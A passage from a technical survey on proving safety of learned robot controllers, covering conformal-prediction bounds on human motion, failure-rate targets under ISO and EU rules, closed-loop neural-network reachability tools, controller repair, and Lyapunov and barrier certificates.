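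In a simulated bookshop, a robot needed at least 0.9 to 2.7 seconds to notice that a pedestrian wasn't heading for the door as expected. It took longest in cramped corners, where any step the pedestrian could take was consistent with heading for the door. At the simulated walking speed of 0.6 metres per second, a person covers 1.6 metres in 2.7 seconds. The robot should therefore keep a larger distance in such places, however good its learning algorithm is.

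These analyses estimate only one or two unknown quantities. Researchers usually solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The adaptable neural predictor that Zhao and colleagues tested corrects 360 weights, far too many for this method.

### Error regions around a neural forecast

Conformal prediction works with networks of any size because it only requires their errors on held-out data. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compute smaller sets of positions the person could occupy, based on camera images instead of body markers. A shield then checks the robot's actions against these sets.

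One network finds the person's joints in the images from two cameras, and a program combines the two views into 13 joint positions in space. A second network takes the last 50 poses, which cover two seconds, and predicts the next ten, which cover 0.4 seconds. For each predicted joint position, it also outputs a covariance matrix, which describes the position's uncertainty in each direction.

The network's own estimate of its uncertainty may be wrong, so Thumm and colleagues calibrate it. On held-out recordings, they compute a score for each joint and time step:

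score = (distance between predicted and true position) / √λ,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix and √λ is therefore the standard deviation in the direction where the network is least certain. They then sort the n scores and take the one at position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up. With this value, α, the error region is a ball of radius α√λ around the predicted position. If α is 6 and the network reports a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, for example, the ball has a radius of 18 centimetres.

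A new position then falls inside its ball with probability at least 1 − ε if the new data are exchangeable with the held-out data, which roughly means that both come from the same source. Thumm and colleagues set this probability to 99.99 per cent, which requires at least 9,999 held-out scores. The shield uses these balls instead of SaRA's and enlarges them at 2 metres per second to cover the time between two predicted steps.

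They tested the regions on Human3.6M, a standard collection of motion recordings. For comparison, they also expanded the calibrated region around the last observed pose at 2 metres per second, as ISO 13855 suggests.

| Method | Median volume of a region | 95th percentile | Positions outside their region | Bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth at 2 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 3.244 m³ | 0.0005% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
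| Conformal, one α per joint and time step | 0.090 m³ | 0.651 m³ | 0.016% | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one α for the whole forecast | 0.413 m³ | 6.352 m³ | 0.0001% | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Network's own uncertainty, uncalibrated | 0.011 m³ | 0.174 m³ | 0.68% | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The main version, in the second row, gives regions with a median volume 7.6 times smaller than regions that grow at 2 metres per second. Since the regions are balls, their radius is about half as large, 28 centimetres instead of 55. That is still a large gain for an arm working next to someone. But the bound on dangerous failures is about six times higher, so some of the extra room to move comes from accepting more risk.

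Calibration made the biggest difference to safety. With the uncalibrated regions, the bound corresponds to one dangerous failure every 62 hours. Even the calibrated regions missed slightly more often than intended, at 0.016 instead of 0.01 per cent. This is probably because the held-out recordings came from one person and the test recordings from another, so the two sets weren't fully exchangeable.

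### The monitor for unfamiliar poses

The calibration may not hold for poses unlike those in the recordings, where the error can grow much faster than the network's reported uncertainty. Thumm and colleagues therefore score each camera image and each sequence of poses by how unfamiliar it is. The score uses the network's gradients, which measure how much its output would change if its weights changed slightly. They set the alarm thresholds so that about 90 per cent of familiar data would pass.

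When the monitor rejects an unfamiliar image, the program fills the gap with the pose it had predicted for that moment. The forecast needs 50 poses in a row, so without this step, a monitor that rejected 5 per cent of images at random would make 92 per cent of sequences unusable. The program accepts a new forecast only if the sequence looks familiar and the last three poses came from real images. Otherwise it continues with the old forecast, which runs out after ten steps.

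Compared with requiring 50 good images, this reduced interruptions by 24 per cent and raised the average prediction error by only 1.9 per cent. But only about 75 per cent of forecasts were valid. Reusing old forecasts also weakens the guarantee, because the calibration didn't include them.

It's less clear how well the monitor would catch a dangerous pose. It distinguished images of humans from images of tigers almost perfectly, but a worker in an unusual posture would be a harder test. In the safety evaluation, it removed only 2 of 436 failed forecasts and made no real difference to the result.

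The monitor also takes up most of the computing time. The whole process took a median of 66 milliseconds per forecast on a powerful graphics card, including 45 for the two familiarity scores. At 25 frames a second, a new image arrives every 40 milliseconds. The shield can keep checking against the latest forecast, but that forecast is already out of date when it arrives. Individual forecasts can take longer than the median, and Thumm and colleagues leave guarantees on the computing time to future work.

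### From missed positions to failures per hour

Most missed positions are harmless, because the arm is somewhere else. Thumm and colleagues count a dangerous failure only if the shield approves a movement and the arm then touches the person. They bound the rate of such failures per hour by

N · P(F) · P(D | F).

Here N is the number of checks per hour, which is 900,000 at one check every 4 milliseconds. P(F) is the probability that at least one joint leaves its region during a forecast, and P(D | F) is the probability that this leads to a dangerous contact.

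The recordings gave 0.013 for P(F). To estimate P(D | F), the researchers replayed the failed forecasts in a simulation 265 billion times. Each time, they placed the person at random within 10 metres of the robot and started the arm at a random point in a pick-and-place movement. Four of these runs ended in a dangerous contact. At the confidence level they chose, this limits P(D | F) to about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹, and

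900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷.

The bound holds with 99.999 per cent confidence, but only for the simulated conditions, in which the person was in the robot's workspace for 2.3 minutes per hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, 2.5 minutes per hour would raise the bound above 10⁻⁶, and a worker who spent half of each hour there would face about 13 times the published rate. The formula would work for such a workplace, but the researchers would have to repeat the simulation with more realistic positions.

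The confidence level also covers only sampling error. All the test recordings show one person, so it doesn't cover people who move differently. Thumm and colleagues removed recordings in which someone moved faster than 2 metres per second, which suggests that people sometimes exceed that limit.

They also tested the system on a real arm, using one depth camera instead of the two cameras that the published bound is based on. The arm always stopped before the person could reach it, but they don't report the number of tests.

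### What the rules ask of a learned safety function

The target of 10⁻⁶ comes from ISO 13849-1, a standard for the parts of a machine's control system that keep people safe. The standard rates these parts from performance level a to e. Level d requires an average of fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or less than one in 114 years of continuous operation. A risk assessment determines which level each application needs, and level d is a common target for robots that work alongside people.

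Thumm and colleagues call their failure rate figure necessary but not sufficient for level d. They say the standard also requires a suitable control architecture, ways to detect faults, protection against a single cause disabling several parts at once, and measures against design and software errors. Their system has a single channel, so one broken camera or computer could disable it. A second, independent sensor system would address part of the problem.

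ISO 10218 sets the safety requirements for industrial robots. Thumm and colleagues cite a 2021 text of it for level d, but ISO published a new edition in 2025, which a manufacturer would have to use instead.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, as a paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms. Some sources still give 14 January, the date in the original text. The EU later corrected that date, according to a table by IBF Solutions.

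According to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), the regulation requires an independent body to always assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function, as well as machinery that contains such systems. The machinery must also stay within defined limits however its behaviour evolves. A *Joint industry position* asked the European Commission to delay the assessment rule by at least 24 months, so manufacturers should check the latest text.

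It's debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights stay fixed after training, as Thumm and colleagues' do. Gowling WLG interprets the rule broadly and expects it to cover any machinery that uses machine learning for safety. A motion predictor that keeps adapting to the worker would fit the wording much better. The original shield has an advantage because its safety function contains no machine learning. It keeps the learned policy's proposed movements within limits, whatever the policy learns.

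A camera system that detects people could also have come under the EU's AI Act, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out. But in May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to take machinery out of the act's directly applicable rules for high-risk systems. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises this change because the Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). They must still assess the risks of each machine and consider the current state of science and technology. A failure rate based on recordings of one person would be hard to defend in that assessment.

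## Proving that a neural controller keeps a robot safe over many steps

The shield on Thumm and Althoff's robot arm works because the arm can always brake to a stop. An aircraft in flight can't do that, and a spacecraft keeps drifting after its thrusters shut off. For such machines, engineers would like to prove before deployment that the neural controller itself never steers them into danger. The proof must cover the whole closed loop and every starting state in a given set.

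Researchers compare their tools for this on shared problems. ARCH-COMP is the yearly competition of a workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems, and its category AINNCS covers systems with neural controllers. The 2025 collection contains nine systems, which give twelve problems. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe all of them, including these three:

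- In adaptive cruise control, a car follows another car that brakes. The state consists of six variables: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The controller has five layers of 20 ReLU neurons. For 50 steps of 0.1 seconds, the gap must never fall below 10 metres plus 1.4 times the follower's speed, which comes to 52 metres at 30 metres per second.
- The unicycle is a simplified car with four state variables: two for its position, one for its heading and one for its speed. Its controller has a single hidden layer of 500 ReLU neurons. Within 50 steps of 0.2 seconds, the car must reach a small box around the origin and have almost stopped.
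- In spacecraft docking, a craft approaches another one. Four variables give its relative position and velocity, and the controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. For 40 steps of one second, the craft must keep to a speed limit that gets lower as it gets closer.

### Pushing a set of states forward

Forward reachability computes where the robot could be after each step. In its simplest form it works with boxes, which give a lower and an upper limit for each state variable:

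1. Take the box of possible starting states.
2. Use bound propagation to find limits on the commands that the controller can give anywhere in the box.
3. Put the box and these limits into the robot's equations of motion. The result is a new box that contains every state the robot could be in one step later.
4. Check whether the new box touches any unsafe state. If it doesn't, go back to step 2 with the new box.

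If no box touches an unsafe state within the time horizon, the robot is safe for that long. If a box touches one, the result is inconclusive, because the box over-approximates the states the robot can reach. To prove that the robot reaches a goal, the program must find a step at which the whole box lies inside the goal.

### Why the boxes swell

A made-up cart shows what goes wrong. Its position p and velocity v both start somewhere between −1 and 1, and there is a wall at p = 2.5. The controller gives a command u every half second:

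p′ = p + 0.5v

v′ = v + 0.5u

If the network stays on one of its linear pieces, where u = −p − v, it adds no error, so any slack must come from how the program handles the sets.

Using the steps above, the program finds that u, and therefore v′, lies in [−2, 2]. One step later, the position could be anywhere in [−2.5, 2.5], which touches the wall. But substituting the controller's formula gives v′ = 0.5v − 0.5p, which never leaves [−1, 1]. Because the program bounded the command and the velocity separately, it allowed for the strongest push to the right while the cart was already moving right at full speed, a situation in which the controller would push left.

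Substitution fixes the error within a step, but a similar error remains between steps. After one step, the cart can be at p = 1.5 only if it started with p = 1 and v = 1, which makes its new velocity 0. The new box, with p in [−1.5, 1.5] and v in [−1, 1], also contains the state p = 1.5, v = 1. The cart never reaches that state, but the program still computes its next position, p = 2.

Symbolic methods avoid this by writing every later state as a formula in the starting values p₀ and v₀. Here

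p₂ = 0.75p₀ + 0.75v₀ and p₃ = 0.375p₀ + 0.75v₀,

so the position is at most 1.5 after two steps and 1.125 after three. The table gives the furthest position that each method allows.

| Step | Command and velocity bounded separately | Formula substituted, new box at each step | Formula in the starting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.38 | 2.63 | 1.13 |
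| 4 | 7.81 | 3.44 | 0.56 |

The cart is actually settling down near the origin, while both kinds of box grow until they hit the wall.

For a real robot there is usually no exact formula, because the network switches between linear pieces and the equations of motion contain sines and products. Symbolic methods instead use upper and lower bounds that are linear in the starting values. A Taylor model is more flexible: it is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the remaining error. For example, when an angle θ is between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, θ − θ³/6 approximates sin θ with an error of at most 0.0003. The polynomial can follow curves more closely than straight lines can. The error intervals still accumulate from step to step, but the total error grows more slowly than with linear bounds.

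Replacing these boxes with zonotopes also helps. A zonotope has parallel opposite faces and can tilt. After each step, the cart's true set of states is a tilted parallelogram, which a zonotope stores exactly. CORA, one of the competition's long-standing tools, uses zonotopes and a curved generalisation of them.

### Branch and bound across the whole horizon

CLIPPER, a tool from Akinwande and colleagues, applies branch and bound to the closed loop. It copies the controller and the equations of motion once for each time step and chains the copies into one large graph. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can already bound the network's part of this graph. For a nonlinear term in the equations, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, CLIPPER lays a grid over the current box, finds limits on the term at the grid points, and fits one linear function above all of these limits and another below them.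 These functions enter the same calculation as the bounds on a ReLU, and CLIPPER can tune their slopes in the same way.

CLIPPER first computes a new box at each step, which takes little computation. If a box fails the check, it recomputes that step with linear bounds in the starting values. If those bounds are still too loose, it can split the starting set, the neurons, or the set of states halfway through the run. For instance, it can split the states at step 15 into headings above and below some value, then compute tighter bounds for the later steps of each half. In a test on two problems with 96 pieces each, splitting the states halfway through made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, and it took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

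CLIPPER never split a neuron on the competition problems. In its first pass over the unicycle, only 7 of the 500 neurons were undecided. Most of the slack came from the equations of motion, so a better network verifier alone would achieve little for controllers of this size.

The next table shows the eight problems where there was something to prove. Times are in seconds, on a desktop computer with a mid-range graphics card. OvertPoly encodes the controller and the motion as one mixed-integer program, and immrax uses intervals.

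| Problem | State variables | Hidden neurons | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| TORA 1 (cart with a rotating actuator) | 4 | 300 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 562 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 500 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | no proof | 3,941 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 192 | 30 | 3.5 | no proof | 20.0 | unsupported |
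| Navigation 1 | 4 | 128 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | no proof | unsupported |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 128 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | no proof | unsupported |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 192 | 50 | no proof | no proof | no proof | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 | no proof | no proof | no proof | unsupported |

CROWN-Reach, which combines Taylor models for the motion with bound propagation for the network, proved only the attitude problem, in 2.4 seconds.

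Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 problems and CORA solved 8. Those counts include four problems whose specifications fail in simulation, which a tool was credited with solving if it finished computing the sets. On the eight problems in the table, CLIPPER proved six specifications and CORA proved five. But CORA produced the tightest final set on six of the 12 problems, and CLIPPER on only two. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because CLIPPER reports its results as upright boxes, which fit badly when the set of states rotates, as it does when a vehicle turns.

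These results come from their own runs, not the official competition. They checked each tool's settings against those its developers use in the competition, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But they ran every tool in discrete time, which required modifying CROWN-Reach, while the original problems are in continuous time.

The networks in the two navigation problems have the same size, but the designers trained the second to be robust against disturbed inputs. CORA verified the second network 36 times faster than the first, and CLIPPER verified it 8 times faster. This is only one pair of networks, but it suggests that training a controller with verification in mind can save more time than switching to a better verifier.

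No entry in the table proved the docking problem safe. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry in the 2025 competition certified the problem's full starting region either. The narrow safety margin at the start, less than 2 per cent, helps to explain why. The speed limit is 0.2 metres per second plus 0.00205 times the distance in metres, and the craft may start 99 metres away at 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403. Even a small over-approximation therefore puts the computed speed over the limit in the first few steps.

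Working in discrete time also limits the proofs. Akinwande and colleagues compute each step with Euler's rule, which assumes that all rates of change stay constant during the step. The computed state therefore differs from the true one, and the proof doesn't cover the time between steps. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the difference is usually small. For TORA 1 they list a step of one second, but at that length Euler's rule would put the cart outside its permitted range at the third step, whatever the controller did. The listed value is probably a mistake, in which case the proof covers less than the 20 seconds it seems to.

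### Working backwards from the danger

Another method, backward reachability, starts with the unsafe states and finds the earlier states that lead to them. In the cart example, the next position is p + 0.5v, so the cart hits the wall in one step if p + 0.5v ≥ 2.5. It is at the wall after two steps if 0.75p + 0.75v ≥ 2.5, which means p + v ≥ 3.33. In the starting box, p + v is at most 2, so a cart that starts there can't be at the wall after two steps. The method repeats this for every number of steps up to the horizon.

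When there are disturbances, we have to distinguish states that may lead to a target from states that must. Suppose a gust can shift the cart by up to 0.1 in either direction. The cart may hit the wall in the next step if p + 0.5v = 2.45, and it must hit the wall if p + 0.5v is 2.6 or more. To prove that the cart avoids the wall, we need every state that may lead there, and the proof is still valid if the set we compute is too large. If we instead want to prove that the cart reaches a goal, we need states that must lead there, and the computed set can safely be too small.

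A neural controller makes both sets hard to compute. An inactive ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, so many states produce the same command and the network can't be run in reverse. A program has to search the robot's whole operating range instead, which is far larger than a typical box of starting states.

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, shrink this range in rounds. For each state variable, they use a mixed-integer program to find the lowest and highest values from which the robot may reach the target. These limits form a smaller box, on which they can compute tighter bounds for the network and the equations of motion. They repeat this until the box stops shrinking noticeably.

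The improvement was largest on the attitude problem, where the program worked five steps back from the unsafe states. An earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP, returned a box that fills 63 per cent of the operating range, so it rules out few states. The new method reduced this to 0.02 per cent in less time. To find states that must lead to the goal, the best of the paper's methods samples points, proposes a box among those that reach the goal, and uses forward reachability to confirm that every state in the box reaches it.

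FABRIC then combines the two directions, running forward from the starting states for most of the horizon and backward from the goal or the unsafe states for the last few steps. If the final forward set is inside the set that must lead to the goal, the robot reaches the goal. If the forward sets have avoided the unsafe states and the final one is outside all the sets that may lead to them, the robot is safe. The table shows the times in seconds for the medium-sized controllers. A single forward-only run checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

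| Problem | Steps forward + backward | Forward only | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding danger | FABRIC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |

FABRIC more than halved the time for the unicycle, and for a unicycle controller with 1,000 neurons it was 3.7 times faster than forward analysis. It was slower on the other two problems, though on the attitude problem it still helps someone who only needs to prove that the aircraft avoids danger. Akinwande and colleagues chose the number of backward steps by hand and leave automating the choice to future work, so one can't yet tell in advance whether the method will help.

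FABRIC and CLIPPER both improve on the same forward method, OvertPoly. On CLIPPER's version of the unicycle, CLIPPER was about 50 times faster than OvertPoly, a much larger gain than FABRIC's. The comparison is rough because the two papers use different controllers, but it suggests that moving the work to a graphics card matters more than the direction of the analysis. Combining the two approaches seems possible.

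### Controllers with a memory

All the controllers so far compute each command from the robot's current state alone. A recurrent network also uses a hidden state, a set of numbers it carries from one step to the next, so its command can depend on what happened earlier. This is useful when a single sensor reading doesn't show everything, such as an object's speed. But the robot's state alone no longer determines the next command, so a verifier must also track the hidden state.

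Zhang and Xu (2026) do this with hybrid zonotopes in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*. An ordinary zonotope is the set of points c + Gξ, where c is its centre and each component of ξ can take any value between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope adds variables that can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that link the variables. With n two-valued variables, it can describe up to 2ⁿ separate pieces, enough for every pattern of n undecided neurons.

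One method computes the set of all pairs (x₁, xₜ) such that a robot starting in state x₁ is in state xₜ at step t. Restricting x₁ to the allowed starting states and reading off xₜ gives the forward reachable set. Restricting xₜ to the unsafe states and reading off x₁ gives every starting state from which the robot is in an unsafe state at step t. Both results are exact for the model, so any overlap between the forward reachable set and the unsafe set is a real violation in the model, not a false alarm.

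Every undecided neuron adds one two-valued variable, four continuous variables and three equations at each step, so an exact encoding soon requires a lot of computation. Zhang and Xu therefore let the user limit the number of two-valued variables. For a neuron whose input lies between l and u, the usual linear bounds enclose the ReLU in a triangle of area −l·u/2. The program encodes the neurons with the largest triangles exactly and uses the linear bounds for the rest. A neuron with inputs from −3 to 5 has an area of 7.5, so it takes priority over one with inputs from −0.1 to 5, whose area is 0.25.

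The main example has two carts connected by springs, with four state variables. A recurrent network with 4 units models the carts and another with 8 units controls them. By step 5, nine neurons were undecided, and the program computed the exact forward sets and the starting states that lead into a chosen unsafe region. With steps of 0.1 seconds, this covers less than half a second of motion. Zhang and Xu don't report computing times. They also assume that the hidden state starts at zero, so the proof applies only to a controller that has just been switched on.

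### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

A failed proof may be a false alarm, so the first step is to try tighter bounds. If the controller really is unsafe, it has to be changed, and blocking the last command before the violation often comes too late. For example, a car that is closing in on the one ahead at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to match the other car's speed. If the gap is only 8 metres, every command leads to a crash, so the repair has to change what the controller did earlier. Retraining could fix this, but it changes the controller everywhere and may cause new failures.

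Kresse and colleagues use the failed proof itself to find the repair. Their program, ReachECO, works as follows:

1. Run forward reachability until one of the boxes leads to an unsafe state.
2. Try other commands from that box. If some of them keep the robot safe, record this as a requirement.
3. If none of them does, go back one step and look for a command there that leaves the robot safe for one step longer. Keep going back until a safe command turns up.
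4. Choose one new command for each affected part of the state space so that all the requirements hold and the controller changes as little as possible.
5. Resume the forward analysis from the earliest step that the change affects.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always ends if the horizon and the set of commands are finite, and that it returns either a certified controller or "unknown". As it runs, it stores states from which it has shown that a violation is unavoidable, so later searches can rule them out immediately.

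ReachECO works with differentiable weightless controllers, an unusual type made of small lookup tables that run directly on a chip. Such a controller is trained by gradient descent, like other neural networks. It rounds its inputs, which divides the state space into a finite number of cells, each with one fixed command. The verifier therefore doesn't have to compute bounds on a network's output, and a repair can change the command in one cell without affecting the others.

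In a cruise control task, ReachECO repaired and certified all five controllers tested. Each time, the analysis reached a point where the next set of states lay inside the current one, so the guarantee has no time limit. Repair and certification took 19 seconds on average when ReachECO started with only the definition of a collision, and 2 seconds when it also had the exact set of states from which a crash is unavoidable. Given that same set, a repair based on retraining took 25 seconds and altered 97 per cent of the controller's behaviour, compared with 8 per cent for ReachECO. The 19-second result needed some expert help, because the search was too deep to try every command. Kresse and colleagues therefore allowed only full braking as a replacement.

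On the docking task, ReachECO certified that three controllers were safe until the craft had docked, from a starting region larger than the competition's. This took more than 850 steps of analysis and between 15 minutes and just over an hour per controller. One controller needed no repair and another needed changes in five cells. The third was unsafe in about a quarter of simulated runs from the starting region, and its repair changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a per cent of the total. This is the most impressive result, but the competition's own network remains uncertified. Since one controller passed without repair, the choice of controller type probably contributed at least as much as the repair method.

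A third task, in which a car steers around obstacles, shows how hard it can be to interpret a failed proof. The original controller had no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the verifier reported possible contact with an obstacle at the third step. ReachECO fixed this in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of which the car almost never entered in simulation. Those rarely entered cells could be rare dangers that the simulations missed, or the bounds could have been too loose, but changing them does little harm in either case.

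The guarantees depend on the formulas that enclose the robot's movement between steps. Kresse and colleagues derived these formulas separately for each task, initially with help from AI tools, and then reviewed them. An error in any of them would invalidate the certificate, so a manufacturer should have them checked independently.

### What if the model or the sensors are wrong?

Every proof in this section assumes that the equations of motion are correct up to a stated disturbance. The competition problems allow for almost no disturbance. Akinwande and colleagues list one only for the unicycle, where it can change the speed by at most 0.001 over ten seconds. Wheel slip of 1 per cent at the starting speed of 1.5 would reduce the speed by 0.015. The methods accept larger disturbances, but these widen the sets at every step, and several of the proofs might then fail.

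The starting sets are also tiny. The unicycle's position varies by only 0.05 in each direction, and its heading and speed by 0.01. Covering an area of 10 by 10 with boxes of that size would require 40,000 proofs. At CLIPPER's 79 seconds each, they would take about 37 days on one computer, for just one narrow range of headings and speeds. Larger boxes would require fewer proofs, if the proofs still succeeded.

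The proofs also assume that the controller receives the robot's true state. A real robot estimates its state from cameras and other sensors, and the estimate is always slightly wrong. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, drop this assumption. They write the estimate as x + e, where x is the true state and e an error within known limits. The controller π then gives the command π(x + e), and the robot moves according to

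ẋ = f(x, π(x + e), d),

where ẋ is the rate at which the state changes and d is a disturbance. Once the controller is fixed, the error e is just another outside influence, like a gust of wind, so the analysis can assume the worst value of e at every moment.

Finding that worst value directly is hard for a neural controller, so for each true state x, a network verifier bounds the commands the controller could give for estimates near x. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability then works backwards from the unsafe states, assuming the most harmful command within those bounds. The bounds over-approximate the set of possible commands, so the result is cautious but still sound.

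In the cart example, suppose the estimates of position and velocity can each be off by 0.1. The command u = −p − v can then be off by 0.2, so each step can add another 0.1 of error to the velocity. Over four steps, this raises the furthest possible position from 1.5 to 1.55, so the cart still stays well away from the wall.

The cart's error limit is invented, and it is hard to find a limit that always holds for a real camera. One of Lin and colleagues' test cases is an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second. A network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. Lin and colleagues note that one can always choose limits wide enough to contain every error that will occur. But the proof may fail with limits that wide, and an unusual shadow on the runway could cause an error that exceeds limits taken from test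 images. Engineers can still use the method to compare controllers by computing the safe set for several settings under the same error limits and choosing the setting with the largest set.

The proof can also include the camera. Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on an emergency braking system in which a second network generates the image the camera would see at a given distance. Four extra inputs vary the image's appearance. The guarantee covers the images this network can generate, which may differ from what a real camera records in fog or at night. An earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and could analyse at most three control steps at once. It found neither a proof nor a crash for 3,868 cells, so Akinwande and colleagues applied CLIPPER to those. Some cells may need no network analysis, because a car with enough room will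 stop in time even if the controller never brakes. The image experiments with CLIPPER took 120 hours of computing on a data-centre graphics card, for a system with only two state variables.

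## Lyapunov and barrier functions for guarantees without a time limit

A proof that a robot is safe for a fixed number of steps doesn't rule out a later crash. Suppose a robot starts within 1 metre of its path, its distance from the path grows by 10 per cent at every step, and there is a wall 5 metres from the path. After 16 steps the robot is at most 4.6 metres off the path, so a forward analysis over 16 steps would prove it safe for that period. One step later it can be 5.05 metres off, far enough to hit the wall. Analysing more steps takes more computation and still covers only a limited period.

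Kresse and colleagues avoided this problem in their cruise control task because the next set of states eventually lay inside the current one. Lyapunov and barrier functions let engineers look for such a set directly. Each function assigns a number to every state, and the verifier only has to check how that number changes over one step. If the check succeeds for every state in a set that the robot can't leave, it also holds at every later step.

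### The two kinds of certificate

Let g(x) be the state that follows x under the controller, and let x* be the equilibrium, the state in which the robot should settle, such as a drone hovering on the spot. A Lyapunov function V has to meet three conditions on a set S that the robot can't leave:

- V(x*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in S
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for every x in S

The constant κ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how fast V must fall. With κ = 0.1, V loses at least 10 per cent per step, so less than 1 per cent remains after 44 steps. Because V shrinks towards zero and is zero only at x*, the robot must approach x*. V behaves like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, though it need not be a physical energy. The region of attraction of x* is the set of all starting states from which the robot converges to x*, and S is a proven part of that region.

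A barrier function h is negative at every unsafe state. In discrete time, the condition is

h(g(x)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x) for every x with h(x) ≥ 0,

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. The right-hand side can't be negative for these states, so h(g(x)) can't be negative either. A robot that starts where h is zero or positive therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

A barrier function guarantees less than a Lyapunov function, because it shows only that the robot stays safe, not that it settles at an equilibrium. For example, it can show that a patrol robot circling a building for ever never touches the wall, even though the robot has no equilibrium to approach. A Lyapunov function V also gives a barrier function, h(x) = ρ − V(x), where ρ is a chosen limit on V.

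### A condition that is itself a network

For example, suppose a robot on a line moves from x to x + 0.5u at each step. Its controller is the small network u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals −x, so the next state is g(x) = 0.5x. The certificate is V(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. Then V(g(x)) = 0.5|x|, so V halves at each step.

With κ = 0.1, the verifier has to show that

F(x) = V(g(x)) − 0.9·V(x) ≤ 0.

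F is also a ReLU network. Its first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The next state is a weighted sum of these, g(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(−x). The second layer computes ReLU(g(x)) and ReLU(−g(x)), and the output is their sum minus 0.9 times the sum of the first layer's outputs. An ordinary network verifier can therefore check the condition. For a real robot, F also includes the equations of motion, so the verifier must be able to bound sines and products.

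### Why states near the equilibrium need special treatment

Suppose a program tries to prove F(x) ≤ 0 on [0, 1] with interval arithmetic and splitting. On a piece from a to b, V(g(x)) is at most 0.5b and 0.9·V(x) is at least 0.9a. The proof succeeds on that piece if 0.5b ≤ 0.9a, as it does on [0.5, 0.75] and [0.75, 1]. But on a piece from 0 to b, the upper bound on F is 0.5b, which is positive however small b is, so the program could keep halving that piece forever. The true value of F is −0.4|x|, which is zero at the equilibrium, so any overestimate of F there makes the upper bound positive.

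Linear bounds are exact on [0, b] in this example, but they fail on any piece that has the equilibrium in its interior. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) therefore changes how α,β-CROWN splits the states, giving priority to cuts through the equilibrium.

A small tolerance also helps. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, the 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues, includes an example that requires only F(x) < 10⁻⁶. With this tolerance, the piece next to zero passes after 19 halvings for the robot on a line. However, the proof then shows only that V falls to about 10⁻⁵, so the robot gets very close to the equilibrium but may not reach it. For continuous time, the tutorial leaves out a small region around the equilibrium and proves that the robot enters it in finite time. In both cases, the weaker guarantee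 hardly matters if the robot's sensors are too imprecise to detect the remaining distance to the equilibrium.

### Posing the condition on a box

α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input sets, while the set S usually has curved edges that depend on V. One workaround is to prove that V falls throughout a box B and then find the largest suitable set inside it. Li and colleagues consider this too demanding, because it often fails even when a valid certificate exists. For example, B may contain states from which no command could save the robot. They ask the verifier to prove this for every x in B instead:

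V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) is in B.

The check passes automatically for states with V(x) ≥ ρ, so the certificate covers only S, the part of B where V is below ρ. From a state in S, the robot stays in B and V falls, so its next state is also in S.

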